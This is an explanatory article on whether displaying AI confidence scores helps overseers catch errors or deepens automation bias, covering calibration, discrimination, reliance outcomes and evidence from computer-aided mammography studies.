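# Does displaying AI confidence improve human oversight or deepen automation bias?

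## What is an AI confidence display, and what are automation bias and complacency?

An AI confidence display shows a person using an AI system the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. This estimate, called the confidence score, can appear as a percentage, a label such as "high", a colour or a phrase. For instance, a radiologist reading a mammogram (a breast X-ray) may see an outline around a pale spot and, beside it, the words "92% likely malignant". The radiologist is an overseer, a person whose task is to check an AI system's output and accept, correct or reject it.

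The number could change the radiologist's work in two opposite ways. It could help the radiologist catch more of the AI's errors by showing where to spend effort, so that a spot marked 92% gets a quick confirmation while one marked 55% gets a comparison with older images and perhaps a colleague's opinion. Or it could lead the radiologist to stop looking too early, and so to send a healthy woman for a biopsy after seeing 92%, or to miss a real tumour marked 4%. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's advice with the number against people who see the same advice without it. Most studies of computer aids in radiology instead compared readers with an aid against readers without one, so they tested the advice as a whole.

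### Where confidence scores come from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its last step turns internal scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the categories, and developers treat the highest value as the probability of that category. Language models similarly assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) they write, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Longer answers score lower because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

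Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. Nine matching answers out of ten would give a confidence of 90%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid, which takes the most common answer from four attempts and averages the confidence the model stated in the attempts that gave that answer.

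The simplest way to get a confidence level is to prompt the model to add a percentage to its answer, which is usually called verbalized confidence. This works for almost any task, and chatbot users rarely see any other kind of confidence display. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the reply, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities.

These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open language models' answers to questions from four datasets and changed only the text placed before each answer when reading off its token probabilities. The answers' average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Their accuracy was the same in both cases, so a developer's choice of prompt could change the confidence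 an overseer sees from 15% to 73%.

Designers also choose how to show the score. Mammography tools commonly use a scale of 1–10 or 0–100, according to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (2025), and many add a heat map, which colours the suspicious area. Language models also give cues by hedging or refusing to answer. Software can also use a score without showing it to anyone, to decide which cases a person reviews. This is called routing, and it can help or fail for reasons largely unrelated to how people react to a number.

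### What the number refers to

A confidence score is supposed to differ from case to case, unlike an accuracy figure such as "90% accurate", which summarizes a system's record over many cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate this with two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which warns users of possible errors. The other's confidence doesn't follow its correctness, so users can't use it to tell errors from right answers.

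A probability of disease is also different from a probability that the AI is right. If the box reads "8% likely malignant", the AI's answer is in effect "benign", and the AI is 92% confident of it. A score near 50% signals doubt. Product literature does not always distinguish the two probabilities. Lunit, a South Korean company, sells a mammography program called INSIGHT MMG. In clearance documents published by the US Food and Drug Administration, FDA (2026), the program's "abnormality score" reflects the likelihood that a malignancy is present. A sales sheet for the same product family, Lunit (2026), describes scores to doctors as indicating "AI confidence level not severity". A doctor who has read only the sheet could reasonably think a score of 5 means the AI is unsure, when it means the AI has found almost nothing to suggest cancer.

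Even a plain probability of disease depends on the population used to calculate it. iCAD's *ProFound AI DBT 3.1.(1-3) Software Labeling and User Manual* (2024) covers a program for breast tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. The program gives each finding and each case a score from 0% to 100%. A score of 90% means that 90% of similar findings in the company's database were malignant, but iCAD weights that database so that half of it is cancer. About 6 in 1,000 women who come for routine screening have cancer. iCAD warns more than once in the manual that the scores are therefore not clinical probabilities.

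In a population where half the women have cancer, a score of 92% means odds of 92 to 8, or 11.5 times the starting odds. In screening, about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, so the starting odds are 6 to 994. Multiplying those by 11.5 gives odds of about 0.07, or a probability of roughly 6.5%. An overseer who took "92% likely malignant" at face value could therefore overestimate the probability of cancer about fourteenfold. iCAD's own projections are similar. On standard scans from one manufacturer, Hologic, the company expects about 42 of every 1,000 screened women to score between 90 and 100, and about 2 of those 42 (5%) to have cancer. The next band down, 80 to 89, has a higher rate of 16%, but only about 8 women in 1,000 fall into it. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of screening mammograms, similarly found that slightly under 90% of women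 in the top 5% of AI risk scores had no cancer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A system is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin.

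However, good calibration is not enough to help an overseer. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right and reports 80% confidence in every one. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores are useless for finding the 20 errors because right and wrong answers have the same score. An overseer with time to check 20 answers would have to choose them at random and could expect to find 4 errors.

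A second model might also be right 80 times out of 100, but give 95% confidence to 80 of its answers and 20% to the other 20. If 76 of the first group and 4 of the second are correct, this model is perfectly calibrated too, since 76 out of 80 is 95% and 4 out of 20 is 20%. An overseer who checks the 20 low-confidence answers will encounter 16 of the model's 20 errors. Unlike the first model, the second has discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

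The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the second has 0.875. Four of the second model's errors are still in the 95% group. An overseer who checks only low-confidence answers will accept all four of these confident errors (wrong answers with high confidence).

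Discrimination can also exist without calibration. If the second model showed "99%" instead of 95% and "90%" instead of 20%, the order of its answers would stay the same, so its AUROC would not change. But few people would double-check an answer marked 90%, even though four in five of those answers would be wrong.

Real systems can fail on either count. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models, asked simply for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the same questions, with AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8, so the models held some information about their likely errors that their stated confidence did not reflect. Stated confidence was more informative in Kim and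 Kang's experiment, which used models of similar size and a different prompt, with an average AUROC of 0.70. Users usually cannot look up whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration figures in none.

Medical studies use related measures that concern disease, not the AI's errors. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or program correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

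A program that produces a score has no single sensitivity or specificity until somebody picks a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. In the FDA's documents, Lunit's program has an AUC of 0.910 on 2,412 mammograms, with a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 81.5% at its default cut-off. This AUC is calculated the same way as the AUROC above, but it measures how well the program separates women with cancer from women without it, not how well an overseer could use the score to spot the program's mistakes.

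### Automation bias and complacency

Concern about how well people oversee automation predates modern AI and comes largely from aviation. In 1997 the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They said it was commonly caused by false alarms, often because designers had set an alarm without considering how rare the danger was. Ignoring rarity in the same way would make iCAD's 92% misleading. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work beside it. Parasuraman and Riley also listed how noticeable the indicators of the automation's state are among the influences on monitoring, and a confidence display is one such indicator.

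Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from studies of pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly scenarios in which automated aids could mislead them, and described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy patient because a program outlined a harmless calcium deposit. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the program left unmarked.

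A confidence score can cause omission errors in a second way. Besides leaving a problem unmarked, the system can now give it a low score, which looks like evidence of health. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because one expects it to work. It differs from automation bias, which affects decisions. A pilot who stops scanning the instruments during an uneventful flight is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, without checking the other gauges, shows automation bias, and may have been fully alert. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both and concluded that they overlap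 and that attention is central to both. People became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Experts were prone to both. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA-funded experiment, concludes that automation bias does not come from a general tendency toward complacency. It compared how people handled exactly the same events with and without an automated aid, and attributed the omission errors to the presence of the aid. This rules out the explanation that participants were simply careless and would have missed the events anyway, but the aid may still have made them watch less closely. That is close to what Parasuraman and Manzey mean by complacency, so the experiment's finding is probably compatible with theirs.

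The cause of over-reliance matters to anyone designing a display. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that the person trusted the machine too much, which makes more training seem like the remedy. People can miss unflagged problems for other reasons, and training will not fix all of them. Below, "over-reliance" means accepting wrong advice, whatever the cause.

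### Appropriate reliance and its four outcomes

Most of this research now shares the goal of appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The phrase owes much to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which separated trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People may rely on a system they distrust because they lack the time to do otherwise, or leave off one they trust because switching it on takes too much effort. Lee and See gave examples of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Lee and See also applied the word "calibration" to people, meaning how well a person's trust matches what the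 system can do, and used "resolution" for how finely that trust follows changes in the system's ability. A good confidence display would improve resolution by making trust rise and fall with the quality of each answer.

The AI's advice is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented. They show the outcomes for 1,000 yes-or-no cases, first without a confidence display and then with one. The AI is right in 900 of the cases.

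| AI's answer | Overseer | Outcome | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | accepts | appropriate reliance | 800 | 870 |
| Right | rejects | under-reliance | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong | accepts | over-reliance | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | rejects | appropriate reliance (error caught) | 60 | 40 |

In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so the overseer's final decisions are correct in 860 cases without the display and 910 with it. Accuracy rises from 86% to 91%, and agreement with the AI rises from 84% to 93%. These figures don't show that the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer finds and corrects, has fallen from 60% to 40%. Accuracy rises anyway because the AI is right nine times in ten, and a small improvement on those cases outweighs a large decline on the rest. If the overseer is there to stop the AI's mistakes, the display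 has made oversight worse.

This pattern appeared among real participants in the NASA-funded experiment. People with the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked and made the omission errors on the events where it failed.

High agreement is especially hard to interpret because an overseer who agrees with an accurate AI may have checked every case or none (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners across four diagnostic tasks. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely by task. The influence was largest for X-rays, while clinicians reading MRI scans tended to keep their first judgement.

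Researchers can separate these cases by having each person answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. This gives two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A person who relies perfectly on the AI scores 1 on both, and one who always defers to it scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

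Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of step-by-step procedure and 20 tested novices. Professional overseers often work differently. Under the FDA's clearance, doctors view Lunit's output after finishing their own first reading, which is close to the experimental procedure. But iCAD intends its program for use during the reading, so the radiologist may see the score before forming an opinion.

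## When could a confidence score help an overseer catch more errors?

A confidence score can help an overseer catch more errors only by shifting their effort from high-confidence answers to low-confidence ones, because it doesn't make any single answer easier to check. The overseer then catches a larger share of the low-confidence errors and a smaller share of the high-confidence ones.

In an invented example, an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Without a confidence display, the overseer catches 60% of the errors at every level of confidence. With the display, the overseer catches 80% of the low-confidence errors but only 30% of the high-confidence ones. If 24 of the 100 errors are high-confidence, the overseer catches 80% of 76 and 30% of 24, or 68 in total, compared with 60 without the display. If 60 of the errors are high-confidence, the overseer catches only 50 at the same rates.

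| Confident errors, out of 100 | Caught without display | Caught with display | Confident errors missed without display | Confident errors missed with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60 | 68 | 9.6 | 16.8 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 24 | 42 |

Let h be the share of the AI's errors that carry high confidence. Let "gain" be the rise in the catch rate at low confidence and "loss" the fall at high confidence. The display changes the overall catch rate by

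(1 − h) × gain − h × loss

which is positive when

h < gain / (gain + loss)

In the example, the break-even point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. If the overseer relaxed only slightly on confident answers, with a loss of 0.05, the display would help as long as fewer than 80% of the errors were in confident answers.

This formula counts every error equally, but confident errors could do more harm, for example if colleagues later in the process skip their own checks because they also see the high score. If a confident error does k times as much harm as a low-confidence one, the condition becomes h < gain / (gain + k × loss). With k = 3, the break-even value of h drops from 0.4 to about 0.18. The display in the first row of the table would then do net harm, even though it helps the overseer catch eight more errors.

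The size of the gain and loss in practice has to be measured. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, note that people often trust an AI more when it gives high confidence, even if its information is inaccurate, so some loss is likely. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, came close to measuring both. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one from a set of 24. The participants decided whether to accept each pick or step in. Some read only the AI's description of the piece it had picked, while others also read an expression of doubt on certain turns.

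In one group, the researchers used the answer key to attach doubt to about half of the wrong picks and none of the right ones. People accepted 34% of the wrong picks that carried doubt, against 59% among people who read the description alone. They also accepted fewer of the remaining wrong picks (37% against 51%), so there was no sign of a loss. In another group, the doubt followed the AI's own uncertainty, which separated right picks from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Acceptance was 16 points lower for wrong picks that carried doubt and 6 points higher for wrong picks that didn't. This matches the pattern of gain and loss in the example, but both differences could be due to chance. The poorly placed doubt also made people more likely to reject right picks, which the catch rate doesn't measure. When a right pick carried doubt, 49% of people accepted it, compared with 87% of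 those who saw no doubt.

### Why discrimination matters as well as calibration

The share h depends mostly on discrimination. If an AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, its errors get high confidence as often as its correct answers do. If such an AI gave high confidence to 85% of its answers, its h would be about 0.85, far above the break-even point of 0.4. The calibrated model described earlier, which split its answers between 95% and 20% confidence, made 20 errors, 4 of them at 95% confidence. Its h is 0.2, so displaying its confidence would help the overseer in the example.

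Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the effect of discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, while holding the AI's accuracy constant. They had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was the most common. In each of 100 trials, people answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and then learned the right one. Four of the five AI assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in AUROC. When the AI's AUROC was 0.5, people's final accuracy was 67%, about what they would have got by copying the AI. It was 69% with an AUROC of 0.76, 73% with 0.89, and 78% with 0.99.

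The fifth assistant was right only 55% of the time, no more often than the participants were on their own, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.99. People who worked with it also reached 78%, so it was more useful than an assistant that was right more often but whose confidence was less informative.

Li and Steyvers also modeled an ideal user, who accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI, given its confidence, is more likely to be right than the user. If that user is right 55% of the time alone, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 82% with the best of the assistants that were 66% accurate. The participants reached 78%, which is close to that, so they used the scores well.

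However, every participant saw a score, so the experiment compares informative scores with uninformative ones and doesn't test whether showing a score is better than showing none. Most of the improvement also came at levels of discrimination that real systems may not reach. The open language models that Kim and Kang tested had an average AUROC of 0.70, and in the dot task the improvement over an uninformative score was only two percentage points even at 0.76.

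Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but the model was right 53% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16, but discrimination, measured by AUROC, stayed about the same (0.64 before and 0.62 after).

Overseers can learn to do some of this correction in their heads. In a later experiment with 200 people, Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked some participants to judge on each trial whether an overconfident AI was right. Their share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. These participants got feedback within seconds, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn that a scan contained a cancer. Practice also can't make a score informative if it is just as high for wrong answers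 as for right ones.

### When the AI's hard cases are also hard for people

The gain depends on whether the overseer can use the extra time well. If an AI is unsure about a blurred scan because the image lacks detail, another five minutes of looking may not help a radiologist read it. If the extra effort in the invented example raised the catch rate at low confidence by only 5 points instead of 20, the break-even point would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3), or about 0.14.

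Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for cases where people could make up for an AI's weaknesses. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public questions on exam subjects, long documents, fact-finding and detecting deception. On the items where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people answering alone. Only 8.9% of all items were answered correctly by people but incorrectly by the AI. The best rule for routing doubtful items to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence could not have guided an overseer, because it was about as good as chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of about 0.50).

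Those participants were laypeople answering from scratch. Experts, or people checking an answer with sources in front of them, might do better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who fact-checked the output of language models. These people were more accurate than the AI assistant on cases where the AI had low confidence. The gain therefore has to be measured for each task and kind of overseer.

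### When checking less is a reasonable choice

An overseer may skim confident answers because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort, rather than out of carelessness or bias. Checking is worthwhile only if the errors it is likely to catch matter enough to justify the work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that much over-reliance comes from people weighing effort against benefit in this way. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the true exit of a maze with help from an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers when the mazes were larger and harder to check. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced over-reliance, because a line that ran through a wall was easy to spot. Written directions ("left, up, right")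 were tedious to follow and did not reduce it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

The participants were paid online workers solving puzzles with little at stake, and the highlighted routes always revealed the AI's mistakes. None of the experiments used a confidence score, but the account can be extended to one. A highlighted route reduces the effort of checking, whereas a high score reduces the expected benefit, since there is probably no mistake to find.

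Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this reasoning into a formula. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it costs if nobody catches it. The best checking time is

κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

and no checking is worthwhile if q is below the threshold q†. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. On those figures an answer with a 20% chance of being wrong deserves about 16 minutes, and one with a 1% chance deserves less than a minute. The overseer would catch about 96% of the errors in the first group and 15% of those in the second. After checking, though, the two groups would be equally safe, with 0.85% of the answers in each still wrong. A low catch rate among confident errors is therefore not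 proof of automation bias.

The saving is no longer reasonable when the score overstates the AI's reliability. If answers marked 99% are right only 90% of the time, an overseer who believes the score still spends less than a minute on each, and about 8.5% are released with errors. In Lijo's model, this tenfold over-trust loses 33.5 minutes per answer, including the damage from missed errors, while distrusting the AI by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. The model may understate the danger because it assumes that errors are equally easy to find wherever they occur. Errors are rarest among confident answers, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out in an analysis of human review of AI output that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

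The threshold for checking also depends on how much of the harm from a missed error falls on the overseer. If only a tenth does, c falls from 600 to 60 and the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%. It then makes sense for the overseer to skip checking an answer with a 9% chance of being wrong, even though a patient or customer bears most of the risk. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a backlog also raises the threshold, because each minute of a reviewer's time becomes more valuable.

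Extra information can worsen the decisions even of an overseer who reads it correctly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse a person who receives AI advice, decides how much further investigation is worth the effort, and then acts. If only two states of the world are possible, such as cancer or no cancer, advice never lowers the average quality of the decisions. The same holds for adding a confidence score to existing advice, since a score is more information. With three or more states, advice can do harm. In one of their examples, a treatment helps severely ill patients, slightly helps mildly ill ones and injures a third group. A doctor without advice would investigate before deciding, but advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip an investigation that would have led to better treatment.

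The guarantee for two states holds only on average. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses a similar model, in which a machine's input always makes decisions more accurate overall but can increase some types of error, such as false positives. A screening clinic could therefore become more accurate while sending more healthy women for biopsies.

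## Why did computer-aided detection make some radiologists less accurate?

Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader, probably made some radiologists less accurate by influencing what they reported. They became less likely to report a cancer that CAD had left unmarked, and they sometimes recalled women for unnecessary tests after it marked healthy tissue. Researchers dispute how often either happened in everyday practice, and a large British trial found CAD useful.

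None of this research tested a confidence display. It compared readers who saw CAD's marks with readers who didn't.

### How CAD worked and how it spread

Early CAD programs searched scanned film mammograms for two common signs of cancer, masses and clusters of tiny calcium deposits, and marked each area that looked like one of them. Radiologists saw only whether an area was marked, with no number attached. A later version of one program came closest to giving a graded signal, by varying the size of its marks. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a study of that version on 10,096 British mammograms from 1996. The study compared radiologists' readings with CAD to the original readings, in which two people had read each mammogram without CAD, so it didn't isolate the effect of the varying size.

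The FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system, on 26 June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, its marks were meant to draw the radiologist's attention to areas that might need a second look "after the initial reading". *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, adds that radiologists must not drop a finding because the software left it unmarked, since CAD doesn't mark every suspicious area. A radiologist who read the images first and kept any unmarked findings could only add recalls after seeing the marks. CAD could then cause false alarms, but it could cause a missed cancer only if the radiologist searched less carefully the first time, knowing that the marks were coming.

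CAD spread slowly until the government paid more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman's team estimated that CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

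Radiologists had reasons besides payment to use CAD. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes an editorial by the statistician Donald Berry, who noted that manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography equipment, that its marks comforted radiologists, and that relying on the marks or their absence might be an effective defence in a malpractice suit. This possible legal protection is troubling for oversight because it could reward a radiologist for agreeing with the software.

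### What happened in ordinary clinics

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of CAD in community practice. The study covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, according to the news report *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. The women had 429,345 mammograms. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during the period and used it on 31,186 mammograms. The team compared these seven before and after the change, and also with the 36 that never used CAD.

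At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after they adopted CAD. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD period had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

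That drop in the area under the curve suggests that radiologists became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but their recall decisions alone don't show this. After adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, CAD was associated with 1.46 times the odds of recalling a woman who had cancer and 0.68 times the odds of clearing a woman who didn't. The product of these figures is 0.99, close to the 1 expected if radiologists had judged the images as well as before but lowered their threshold for recall. The area under the curve comes from a separate model that used ordered assessment categories, so the study doesn't establish how much of the change came from poorer judgement and how much from a greater readiness to recall.

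Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. That cancer might be ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is confined to a milk duct and is usually less dangerous than invasive cancer. DCIS rose from 28% of the cancers found at the seven facilities before CAD to 37% afterwards, possibly because the software was good at spotting calcium deposits.

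*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, a larger 2011 study by the same team, covers 684,956 women, more than 1.6 million film mammograms and 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. Specificity was again lower with CAD, though the change was smaller. Yee gives a typical rise in the false-positive rate from 8% to 9%. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without CAD (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.24), and radiologists using CAD did not find cancers at a smaller size or an earlier stage. Facilities found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms after adopting CAD, compared with 3.6 before, but this raw rate could have fallen because fewer of the women had cancer. The adjusted sensitivity figures showed no sign that radiologists were missing more cancers.

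Supporters of CAD had reasons to doubt these results. In his own study, the radiologist Matthew Gromet had found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. He argues in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity (2008)* that most practices cannot afford a second human reader, while CAD is widely available and offers a comparable benefit. Lehman and colleagues also list weaknesses in the earlier American research: relatively small samples, a focus on older women, film images that were becoming obsolete, and radiologists who were still learning to use the software.

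Lehman's team designed its study to meet these objections. In it, 271 radiologists read 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, using CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. They found more ductal carcinomas in situ with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9), but their sensitivity for these was no higher. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

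The most worrying figures came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, while their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between CAD users and non-users. Lehman and colleagues warn that this was a subgroup analysis and should be "interpreted with caution", and that radiologists may have used CAD more often for harder mammograms, which would lower sensitivity even if the software did no harm.

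The comparison also rests on a small number of cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, these would have included about 230 cancers, so the gap of 6.3 percentage points amounts to about 15 women. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with anything from a large harm to almost none.

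### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

The registries recorded what radiologists decided but not how they used the marks. Researchers at City University in London studied this using material from an earlier British trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker. On average, CAD did not significantly change the readers' sensitivity or specificity. But the software missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how people respond to its failures.

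In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, deliberately including 20 that CAD had missed. In 11 of those 20, CAD had marked only harmless areas, and in the other nine it had marked nothing. Twenty readers from the earlier trial (12 radiologists, seven radiographers trained to read mammograms and one breast clinician) saw the films with a printout of CAD's marks and decided whether to recall each woman.

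These readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when readers used CAD in the earlier trial. The cancers in the new films might have been hard to see, so the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
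| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap is in the cancers with no marks, where readers with CAD were right less than half as often as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see. Six experienced readers reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers judged from their evidence that six of the 30 cancers could not be detected by mammography. With those six excluded, readers were still right about unmarked cancers less often with CAD (33%) than without it (54%).

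However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they decided to recruit the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The second group had half as many radiologists, and eight of its members had not taken part in the earlier trial. The groups may therefore have differed in how readily they recalled patients. The table gives some reason to suspect this, since readers with CAD did worse on every type of cancer, even correctly marked ones, and better on both types of healthy case. Readers who were more reluctant to recall patients would produce the same pattern with or without CAD.

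Converting the percentages to odds gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In four of the five rows, the CAD group's odds of recall were about half the other group's (0.47 to 0.58 times as high). For unmarked cancers, they were 0.31 times as high. A general reluctance to recall could therefore explain about half of the gap on unmarked cancers, and the missing marks could explain the rest. CAD may also have caused some of that reluctance, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

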